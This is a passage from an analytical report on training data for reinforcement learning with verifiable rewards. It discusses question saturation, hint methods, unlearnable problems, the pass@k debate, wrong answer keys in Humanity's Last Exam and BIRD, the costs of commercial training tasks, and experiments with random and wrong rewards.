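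Luo, Tan and colleagues similarly removed questions that needed a language model as judge, which they expected to slow training and add noise. This left about 40,000 questions for training DeepScaleR. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) combined that set with NuminaMath, which contained wrong questions and answers introduced when pages were scanned and converted. The team kept a question only if the majority answer from up to eight R1 attempts was correct, and dropped proofs, multiple choice and questions that R1 answered briefly, leaving about 49,000. *DAPO* rewrote some questions so that their answers would be whole numbers. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, for instance, the new question asked for a + b + c.

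These collections share many questions, so together they contain fewer distinct ones than their combined size. He and colleagues compared their own set with six other open sets and found that the others overlapped heavily with one another, while 82,810 questions in their set appeared in none of the others. Combining the existing sets therefore adds fewer new questions than finding a new source.

### ProRL's questions lose their effect

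A long training run can exhaust even a large set of questions. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is an NVIDIA recipe that trains for thousands of steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. According to *Golden Goose* (2026), only about 25% of ProRL's 136,000 examples, or about 34,000, were still effective for a 1.5-billion-parameter model after more than 20,000 GPU hours. The same recipe stalled after about 300 steps on a stronger model with 4 billion parameters. A stronger model can probably solve more of the questions from the start, so the set runs out sooner.

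Test scores stalled as well. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a ProRL model with the same recipe after its first 3,000 steps, using 16 rollouts per question. The mathematics score rose from 61.69 to 62.08 after 225 more steps, then fell to 62.02 after 535. The logic puzzle score also rose and fell back, while the programming score improved slowly from 52.00 to 52.74.

They then tried 512 rollouts per question. After 191 steps, the mathematics score was 63.03 and the programming score was 54.20. The filter against uniform groups kept 62% of generated samples, up from 41%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the plateau came from too little exploration, not a fundamental limit of reinforcement learning.

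Their result shows that part of ProRL's shortage was a shortage of rollouts. But adding rollouts took a lot of compute. The 191 steps took about 174 hours on 64 GPUs, or 11,000 GPU hours, for gains of one to two points, and 38% of the samples still went to waste. With 512 rollouts, a group is more likely to be all correct or all incorrect than mixed only if the pass rate is below about 0.14% or above about 99.86%, so most of the waste probably came from questions that the model almost never or almost always solved. *Golden Goose* also got both stalled models improving again, using new questions built from ordinary web text.

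A smaller experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, shows the same process. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes through the MATH training problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The share of problems it solved in at least seven of the eight rollouts rose from 16% to 64%. After the fifth pass, the success rate on the training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on separate test problems stayed at about 72%.

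### Questions the model never solves

Saturation leaves behind the questions on which every rollout fails. *QuestA* (2025) expresses the difficulty as a theorem. Suppose the model has only a tiny chance δ of solving a question, and training draws about 1/δ rollouts in total. There is then a substantial probability that training never updates the model. For example, with a success rate of one in a million and a million independent rollouts, the probability of no success at all is

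(1 − δ)^(1/δ) ≈ 0.37

*QuestA* makes success more likely by adding part of a known solution to the question as a hint. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. The model completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, and only 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts are mixed. If the hint supplies the first seven steps, the model completes the remaining three once in eight attempts, and 88% of groups are mixed.

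The model will have no hints when it meets new questions, so later methods try to keep it from depending on them. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) reveals only the steps where the model tends to get stuck, and withdraws them as training proceeds. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar schedule for training a large commercial model. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second model writes the hints after seeing a failed attempt and a reference solution. It does this only when every attempt in the group has failed, and its training favours hints whose benefit carries over when the model answers the question without a hint.

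All of these methods require more than an outcome label, because a hint has to come from a worked solution, or at least from a model that has seen one. They can therefore help a model learn to solve problems that people or stronger models have already solved, but not problems that nobody has solved.

Training on easier questions can also help a model learn to solve a hard one, and it doesn't require a solution to the hard one. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a graph-search task on which their starting model never succeeded. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as did separate methods for rewarding intermediate progress, assigning credit to steps more precisely, and encouraging diverse attempts. Adding easier instances of the same task to the training set solved the problem. Very easy instances alone were not enough, but a mixture of all the easier instances worked, so the researchers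 did not have to find the ideal difficulty.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation. The probability of completing a chain of reasoning is roughly the product of the probabilities of its steps, so it falls exponentially with length. In the ten-step example, if practice on easier questions raised the success rate of each step from 50% to 80%, the success rate of the whole solution would rise from 0.1% to 11%. The hard question would become effective even though the model had never received a reward for it.

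This explanation depends on having easier questions that use the same steps. Such questions are simple to produce for graph search, where a smaller graph needs the same procedure. Prakash and Buvanesh caution that they tested only this kind of task. In competition mathematics, it is harder to know which easier problems will help.

### Hard questions that stay unlearned

A model can also solve a question occasionally during training and still learn nothing from it. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained three small models on math problems with GRPO. They called a problem hard if the model initially solved it less than 10% of the time. They called a hard problem unlearnable if at least one rollout during training was correct but the final model still solved it less than 10% of the time.

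| Outcome | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 25.6% | 31.6% | 14.2% |
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 21.9% | 16.7% |
| No correct rollout | 23.5% | 37.7% | 47.2% |

The percentages are shares of the hard problems. The columns do not add up to 100% because the first two rows include only problems that fell into the same group in all three training runs, while the last row includes problems with no correct rollout in at least one run. Of the hard problems that the models ever solved and that fell into the same group in every run, about half stayed unlearned.

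The gap between the learnable and unlearnable problems remained when the researchers tested whether it arose because successes were too rare. They drew 32 rollouts per problem and built groups with exactly one correct and seven wrong rollouts, reusing earlier successes when necessary. The gap also remained when they used groups of 64 rollouts and when they trained the model to imitate correct solutions from another model. Loosening GRPO's clipping rule or removing the KL term didn't help either.

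The reasoning in the correct rollouts was often poor. On a problem about the volume of a region in space, the model described the region as a flat square and gave two corners a negative coordinate, which the problem ruled out. It then multiplied the area by one eighth without justification and reached the right answer, 32. GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning in correct rollouts lower on unlearnable problems than on learnable ones, and the gap widened during training. Because GRPO weights rare successes heavily, it strongly reinforces this bad reasoning.

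Chen, He and Zhao also compared gradients, the directions in which each problem's correct rollouts would change the network. The gradients of unlearnable problems had little in common with those of other problems or with one another, so learning to solve the rest of the set would do little to help the network solve the unlearnable ones.

Specially written practice problems didn't help either. For each unlearnable problem, GPT-5 wrote five that required the same strategy, as well as subproblems that together led to the answer. The model learned the subproblems easily but made little progress on the originals. This is a reason for caution about the graph-search result, since two problems that look alike to a mathematician may have little in common for a small language model.

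Additional pretraining on selected text, called mid-training, may do more. After 20 billion tokens of it, models had more similar gradients across hard problems than the Llama model they started from, but the researchers did not show that these models then learned the problems they had previously failed to learn. The 10% threshold is also arbitrary, and the largest model tested had 3 billion parameters, so the proportion of unlearnable questions could be quite different in a frontier model. Still, the study shows that the number of effective questions overstates how many will teach the model something, even when every answer label is correct.

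### Does the training add ability?

Yue and colleagues (2025) raised a broader objection in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They argued that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, without extending the range of problems it can solve. If they are right, RLVR on harder questions would make the model more reliable but would not take it beyond the abilities it acquired in pretraining.

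Their evidence uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. For a question with pass rate p, it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 roughly indicates which problems it can solve at all. In one run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell steadily.

This can happen with just two questions. Suppose the original model solves one 30% of the time and the other 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

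Using 32 rollouts per question instead of eight raised the curve slightly, but the original model still solved more problems when both were allowed many attempts. Yue and colleagues left open whether training on a much larger scale would change the result. ProRL's developers replied that prolonged training does extend the range of problems a model can solve. The later comparison in *BroRL* gives this claim limited support because its statistical test measured success in a single attempt. Across more than 10,000 results, the test found that larger groups of rollouts had an average advantage of only a third of a percentage point.

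A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the dispute unresolved. It describes a theoretical argument for the sceptical side, that reinforcement learning only reweights choices the original model already makes and so cannot help if that model never produces a correct answer. Imitating a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raises pass@k. The theoretical argument is weakened by the fact that a language model gives some probability, however small, to almost any text. Whether a model can find a solution therefore usually depends on how many attempts it is given, and training on other questions can change the solution's probability.

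Chen, Zheng and colleagues accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what it means. If a problem succeeds once in eight rollouts, its estimated pass rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already 1 for practical purposes. Raising the pass rate further can't improve that measure. The derivative of pass@k with respect to p is

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

which is close to zero except at very small pass rates. Most updates in ordinary training therefore go to problems that are already within reach, while they make the model's solutions less varied. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass of their run, pass@1 on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, and pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

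They also found problems that the trained model could solve and the original model had failed 256 times, although more problems moved in the opposite direction. Some of this movement could be chance, since a problem with a constant pass rate of 0.2% has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row and about a 40% chance of at least one success in the next 256 attempts. Their experiment with restricted training is better evidence. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above that of the original model. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256, and the drop grew with the success rate. The reward was +1 or −1 without standard GRPO's comparison to the group mean, so a group of rollouts that all failed still changed the model.

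Other work from 2026 confirms that ordinary training can make a model lose abilities. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) followed 150 problems with 320 samples each. The model solved 91 of them at step 50. At step 275, it solved 58 of those 91 and no others. Its correct solutions became more varied early in training and less varied later. They used 18% of the possible types of operation in the original model, 54% at step 50 and 25% at step 275. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the loss occurs on problems that the original model solves unreliably but could solve with repeated attempts.

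Studies of the network's internals differ on how much training changes them. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs the model favours but leaves its internal representation of arithmetic reasoning errors largely unchanged. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features associated with reasoning that emerged during training. These findings can both be true, since the first concerns arithmetic errors and the second a wider set of reasoning features.

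The restricted-training experiment makes it hard to maintain the strong objection that RLVR never adds anything. Good evidence supports the weaker objection that long training with the usual recipe, on questions the model can already solve, makes the model more reliable but narrows its range.

### What harder questions are worth

The value of a harder question depends on what the developer wants from it. Questions of medium difficulty work best for improving reliability in a single attempt. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty*, they gave the best average results for all three models at the same rollout budget. NVIDIA applied a similar rule in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes training for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The team used a language model to judge proofs, which let it include questions that earlier collections had dropped,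 and kept only the 9,597 problems that its model solved in one to three of four attempts. If the goal is to widen the range of problems a model can solve, the work of Chen, Zheng and colleagues suggests that questions on which a small group of rollouts all fail are worth more, although standard GRPO discards them.

Developers can also make solved questions hard again. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) takes questions that a model nearly always solves, finds its rare failures, and starts new rollouts from the opening of a failed attempt. The model recovers from the mistake only some of the time, and the old answer label can still be used to check the result. Training this way on solved MATH questions gave an average score of 44.5%, against 44.0% for newly collected questions of medium difficulty and 40.7% for the same solved questions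 without the failed openings. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) also builds training signal from failed attempts at solved questions. In its experiment, another 443 questions became saturated by step 80, and the method put them back into use while the score on AIME 2025 rose from 22% to 33%.

If these results hold for larger models, a developer needs fewer new questions than the saturation figures suggest. But reused questions can only train methods that help with problems the model already solves. To learn other methods, the model needs new questions with reliable answers, preferably at a range of difficulties, so that learning to solve some helps it solve harder ones. Extremely hard problems with correct answers would be of little use to a model that fails them all, but much more useful to a later model that solves a few by sound reasoning.

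## Commissioned expert questions: Humanity's Last Exam and the market for training tasks

For Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety asked experts for new questions and kept those that the best models of the time got wrong. The filter for *DeepMath-103K*, by contrast, favoured questions that an existing model could already answer. HLE is a test, not a training set, but its records show what it takes to get very hard questions with expert answers.

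### Collecting the questions

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contributors submitted each question with its answer and a worked explanation. Several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, then tried to answer it. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

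Human experts reviewed those 13,000 questions in two rounds. They looked for precise questions with one objectively correct answer, but they did not have to verify the full rationale for an answer if that would take more than five minutes. The first public release had 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI, and a revision in May 2025 had 2,500.

Nearly 1,000 people, most of them active researchers or professors, contributed to Humanity's Last Exam. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The total of $500,000 averages $200 per question in the final set, not much more than the $150 that Scale AI paid for a school arithmetic problem. This average is misleading as a price because most questions earned no prize, and their writers worked for the chance of one and for co-authorship of the paper. It also leaves out the reviewers' time and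 the cost of running several models on every attempt. A laboratory that wanted 100,000 such questions for private training could not offer co-authorship of a well-known paper as part of the pay.

When Humanity's Last Exam was released in January 2025, the models tested answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* with 55.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%. The leaderboard uses only the 2,158 questions without images.

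### Wrong answers in the key

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse's experts and research software found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the listed answers.

One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The listed answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Laboratories have made only five atoms of it. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that some chemists doubt it is noble, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases don't include it. Another question asked how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable after opening in a sterile environment. The listed answer was one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent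 expert read the pharmacy standard as allowing an hour only for vials and requiring staff to use ampoules immediately.

FutureHouse blamed the incentives. Contributors had to write questions that models would get wrong, which encouraged trick questions, and reviewers did not have to confirm the answers.

Phan and colleagues responded with their own expert review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which they added to their paper. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The rate rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule the organisers consider close to FutureHouse's method. They estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole exam. They also note that specialists often disagree about complex health questions, so a disagreement does not prove that the answer key is wrong. This is a fair defence of the exam, but it would not help a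 developer who wanted to train on such questions, because a verifier needs one answer to compare with, and a contested answer is a poor basis for a reward even if it later turns out to be right.

The organisers had already paid for reports of major errors through a bounty programme that closed in March 2025, four months before the audit. They have since started HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they keep correcting and extending.

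### How the filter keeps the author's mistakes

Careless review explains only part of the problem. A filter that keeps questions when models disagree with the author's answer will also keep questions the author got wrong.

Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, and 5% of the answers in the key are wrong. The models can solve 80% of the 950 questions with correct keys, so the filter removes those 760 and keeps the other 190. It also keeps all 50 questions with wrong keys, because a model's answer doesn't match the key whether it is correct or wrong in a different way. Of the 240 questions left, 50, or 21%, have wrong keys.

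If e is the share of wrong keys at the start and a is the share of correctly keyed questions that the models solve, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

The share rises as the models improve, even if the authors are as careful as before:

| Correctly keyed questions that models solve | Correct keys kept | Wrong keys kept | Wrong share of the filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|
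| 0% | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

The calculation assumes that the models never make the same mistake as the author. If they repeat it on 20 of the 50 questions with wrong keys, as they might with a common misconception, the filter removes those 20 and the wrong share in the 80% case drops to 14%. Review after filtering also helps, but to bring the 240 questions back to the original 5%, reviewers would have to find 40 of the 50 wrong keys without discarding any correct ones. This would be difficult because reviewers may stop checking after five minutes.

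HLE's filter was about as strict as the one in the 80% case, since roughly 19% of attempts passed. (An attempt need not have been a new question, so the comparison is loose.)

### Scores before and after correction

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that this happened. A team at Alibaba rechecked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each problem, answer and rationale, frontier models attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For another 1,143, two independent teams proposed repairs and an expert settled on a final version. Some of these repairs changed only the rationale, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because the experts disagreed or lacked the necessary knowledge.

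One of the errors was in a question about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose tokens that the main model accepts or rejects. The question asked what share of tokens the main model should accept if the two models are identical. The answer key gave less than 1, on the grounds that chips introduce tiny numerical differences into the calculation. The theoretical answer is exactly 1. A model that answered 1 would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the filter.

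If the filter kept authors' mistakes, models should score unusually low on the flawed questions and, after correction, about as well as on the other questions. Zhai and colleagues tested several models on the text-only questions before and after correction. In the table, "flawed" questions are those where the experts changed the problem or the answer.

| Model | Flawed questions, original | Flawed questions, corrected | All questions, original | All questions, corrected |
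|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% | 24.9% | 36.4% |

For most of the models, the gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on flawed ones, which implies that about a quarter of the text-only questions were flawed. Gemini 3 Pro's score on the remaining questions works out to about 48%, so it had done far worse on the flawed questions than on the others before the corrections and did about as well on both afterward.

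The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. Models helped to check the questions, so the corrections may favour the models' answers, and a mistake that the models share with a question's author is less likely to be noticed. The figures also don't show how much of the error rate comes from the filter, because very hard questions are also harder to write correctly. An audit of the rejected submissions could separate the two causes.

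The flaws also limit the score a model can reach by answering correctly. If a quarter of the keys were wrong, a model that knew every true answer would score 75%. Some of the repairs were to wording, so the original exam's limit is probably higher, but a score of 55.5% is closer to that limit than to 100%.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got 49 right. Several of its answers were initially marked wrong because of mistakes in the human solutions. This fits the last row of the invented example, where a model solves 98% of the correctly keyed questions and the key is wrong in nearly three-quarters of the cases where the two disagree. With a model that strong, a disagreement is a reason to check the key again before calling the question hard.

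### What laboratories buy

Laboratories now buy tasks as well as questions for training. A task usually comes with an environment in which the model can act, such as a copy of a website or a code repository, and a verifier that scores the result. According to the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, building environments involves a lot of routine programming, and laboratories have outsourced much of it because doing it themselves is slow.

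Barber and Denain's article for the research organisation Epoch AI draws on interviews with 18 people who make or use these tasks. Tasks typically cost between $200 and $2,000 each. Quality control was the main limit on supply, because it was difficult to produce more tasks without letting faulty ones through. Buyers wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. To have an even chance of at least one success, a model needs a pass rate of about 1.1% with 64 attempts or 0.5% with 128.

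Requiring at least one success also removes many questions with wrong keys, which HLE's filter did not do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer gives a newer model 64 attempts at each of the 240 filtered questions from the earlier example. Each attempt has a 3% chance of matching the key if the key is correct, and a 0.2% chance if it is wrong. At least one attempt will match the key on about 163 of the 190 questions with correct keys, but on only about 6 of the 50 with wrong keys. Keeping only the matched questions reduces the share with wrong keys from 21% to under 4%.

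The six that remain could do disproportionate harm because GRPO weights rare successes heavily, so training would strongly reinforce whatever reasoning led to the wrong answer. The rule also does little about verifiers that are too lenient. If a task's tests accept bad work, the model will succeed often enough to satisfy the buyer.

Faults can be common even in a well-regarded set of programming tasks. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, one such set, and a check of 138 of its tasks found substantial problems in 59.4%, according to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data trade.

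### Why a dearer task can be cheaper

Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. Any such figure is proportional to the number of attempts the model makes, their average length and the price of computing. If the estimate is about right, the computing often costs more than the task, and a faulty task wastes the money spent on both.

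Suppose a cheap task costs $500 and 40% of such tasks are faulty, while an expensive one costs $1,500 and 10% are faulty. (These prices and error rates are invented.) With $2,400 of computing per task, the cost of each sound task is

cheap: (500 + 2,400) / 0.6 ≈ $4,830

expensive: (1,500 + 2,400) / 0.9 ≈ $4,330

The expensive tasks are the better buy. But if computing costs only $240 per task, the cheap tasks total about $1,230 and the expensive ones about $1,930. The argument for paying more therefore depends heavily on the estimate of computing costs, and Mechanize has a commercial interest in a high one. A laboratory can also save money by dropping faulty tasks after a few attempts. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the possibility that a faulty task teaches the model something wrong, as well as being wasted.

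Expert time explains much of the price. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys to help train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, $2,000 buys five hours of a lawyer's work and $200 buys half an hour. That time has to cover writing the task, solving it and checking the scoring, and a second expert's opinion costs extra.

硅星人Pro reports that sellers in China quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete record of a piece of work. These records show what a person did, but someone must still judge whether it was right before the records can serve as outcome labels. Chinese laboratories have also become more careful buyers. They calculate the return on their purchases, run ablations (training with and without a batch of data to see what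 it contributes), and blacklist suppliers of poor data. Some vendors reportedly get experts to vouch for machine-made data, so buyers who pay for expert answers may receive model-generated ones.

Specialists at Mercor, one of the largest vendors, prepared 1,928 tasks for training a large Qwen model. The model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). At $200 to $2,000 each, the training tasks would cost between $390,000 and $3.9 million. Mercor published this result and sells such tasks, but if the result holds up, a few thousand well-made tasks can noticeably improve a strong model.

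### How much they spend

Estimates of total spending differ widely, partly because they cover different things. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in *The Information* that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, put Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year and projected three- to fivefold growth into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $50 million would reach only $250 million. *EconoTimes* reports that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, but that estimate is third-hand and covers every kind of labelling.

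Mercor's revenue is a firmer figure. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from developers of foundation models. 茄子 (2026) reports these figures in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, citing a financial document obtained by *The Information*. In June, sales were running at $2 billion a year. Mercor's sales include model evaluation as well as training data, so they do not show how much laboratories pay for hard tasks alone.

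Mercor pays its experts about two-thirds of its revenue. It expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 46% next year, so it must expect to spend less on experts per dollar of sales. One way to do that is to sell the same tasks to several laboratories, and *EconoTimes* notes that vendors already offer standard datasets to more than one buyer. This spreads the cost of an expert's work over more customers but does not increase the number of hard tasks.

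## How many labels are needed and how accurate they must be: tests with few and wrong answers

Two experiments from 2025 are still the best evidence against a shortage of labels. They came close to showing that a model can learn as much from one question as from a thousand, or as much from wrong answers as from right ones. If that were true, laboratories would have little reason to pay experts for more questions and answers.

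### Training on a single question

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model pretrained on a great deal of mathematics. Training on one question raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH test problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 questions gave the same score.

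In the question, the wind pressure on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind's speed, and a wind of 8 miles per hour puts 4 pounds of pressure on 2 square feet. The model has to find the wind speed that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The correct answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, but the answer key has 12.8, so even this one label was slightly wrong.

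The model soon solved the question almost every time, yet its test scores kept rising. It could still learn because each training batch held 128 copies of the question, with eight rollouts per copy. At a pass rate of 99%, a group of eight rollouts contains both right and wrong answers about 8% of the time, so around ten of the 128 groups would still have had a failure to learn from.

A question about a sail covers very little of school mathematics, so most of what the training brought out must have been in the model already. Li and colleagues say that when models imitate worked solutions, a small set is likewise enough only if the original model already has the skill.

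Smaller reductions in the number of questions seem to be more widely achievable. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) held the total amount of training fixed and varied how often each question was used. A twenty-fifth of the questions, each used 25 times, worked about as well as the full set, but at 100 uses the model began to overfit. Training on mathematics brought little improvement in programming or science, so a developer who wants those skills still needs questions and labels in those fields.

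### Random and wrong rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested training without correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B received random rewards in one run and rewards for matching wrong answers in another. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and 24.6 with wrong labels, compared with 28.8 with true labels. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, gives the last figure as 29.1. Llama and OLMo models, however, improved little or got worse, and most of the Qwen model's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

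Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen model had already seen the MATH-500 test. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a set of newer problems, both rates were zero. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, the Qwen model improved steadily with correct rewards, while random rewards gave no reliable improvement and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance.

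How a random reward can bring out a memorised answer still needs explaining, because GRPO's upward and downward pushes on a token should cancel on average when the rewards are random. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the clipping rule, which in their example stops an update from moving a token's probability more than 20% up or down. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the rule cuts off some downward pushes and no upward ones. The model therefore drifts towards tokens it already considers likely. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the pushes roughly cancel. Other researchers calculate that this bias is too small to explain the gains, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

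Memorisation is probably not the whole explanation either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave random rewards to successive versions of OLMo-2, an open model, on newly generated arithmetic problems. At the end of ordinary pretraining, random rewards produced an average gain of 4.3 points, compared with 79.5 for correct rewards. Shortly after the start of mid-training, the average gain from random rewards was 26.8 points. But only four of the eight runs accounted for that gain, and across twelve mid-training versions the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. A developer who relied on random rewards would therefore need correctly labelled test questions to tell which runs had worked.

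The effect of random rewards also depends on the training questions. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that random rewards can help when all the questions come from a narrow field in which the model is already likely to be right, but make the model worse when the questions are varied. In *Olmo 3* (2025), random rewards produced no gain. Its developers took this as a sign that they had kept the test problems out of the training data. That is plausible, but Mao and colleagues' results suggest that a lack of gain can have other causes.

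### Were the wrong labels wrong?

A simpler objection to the result with wrong labels is that some of the labels may be right, so training on them rewards correct solutions. Experimenters often take wrong labels from model answers that a program rejected. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked such answers and found that 16.4% were right, either because the answer key was incomplete or because the program had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

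At that rate, 1,000 supposedly wrong labels include 164 right ones, far more than the one question Wang and colleagues had needed. Zhu and Kang removed the right answers and trained again on only wrong labels. Accuracy on mathematics tests was 8 to 10 points lower than with clean labels, and no higher than when the model was rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that much of the Qwen model's apparent improvement on MATH-500 came from adapting to the format of the prompt.

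According to Gupta and Joshi's account of the experiment, 10% wrong labels lowered the average score on five mathematics tests by 1.5 points, while 100% wrong labels lowered it by 9.8. Wrong labels also reduced pass@k below the original model's for k above one, meaning that the trained model solved fewer problems than the original when each had several attempts.

Zhu and Kang also tried algorithms designed to cope with noisy rewards, and these did about as well as ordinary GRPO. One of them failed even when it was given the true error rates. It assumes an error is equally likely on every question, whereas these wrong labels followed the model's mistakes. The only remedy that worked was rechecking the labels.

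Those errors were deliberate, so Zhu and Kang ran a second test with errors that people had made by accident. They used BIRD, a set of questions that a model answers by writing SQL database queries. Of 600 training examples, 372 (62%) needed correction. Models trained on the original labels were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. The loss is substantial, but smaller than one might expect when most of the labels were faulty.

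In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) report errors in 52.8% of an official 498-question subset of BIRD's evaluation questions. One BIRD question asks which special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query also counts kindergarten. To find such errors, an AI agent ran test queries against each database and reported anything suspicious, and SQL experts made the final decision. After the team corrected a sample, one system's score rose from 62% to 81% and its rank from seventh to first.

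### Wrong keys and faulty checkers

The reward can be wrong because the answer key is wrong or because the verifier misjudges an answer against a correct key. These two kinds of error affect training differently.

Suppose the key for Beth's cookies says 1.5, the result of assuming that she baked only two dozen. Each time the question comes up, rollouts that reach the true answer, 6, get nothing, and rollouts that make this particular mistake get a reward. If the key says 929, probably no rollout will match it, so they all get the same reward and the group drops out. A plausible wrong key therefore does more harm on a single question than an absurd one, but a whole set of absurd keys is still worthless. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) report in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that performance collapsed when Zhu and Kang replaced the keys with random answers, perhaps because GRPO gives so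 much weight to the rare accidental match.

A faulty verifier may instead make errors at random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this case with a single number:

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

J is the difference between the average reward for a correct rollout and the average reward for a wrong one. If J is positive, the theory predicts that the model will end up as accurate as it would have with a perfect verifier, but will take longer to get there. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, the model gets worse.

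| Source of the reward | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
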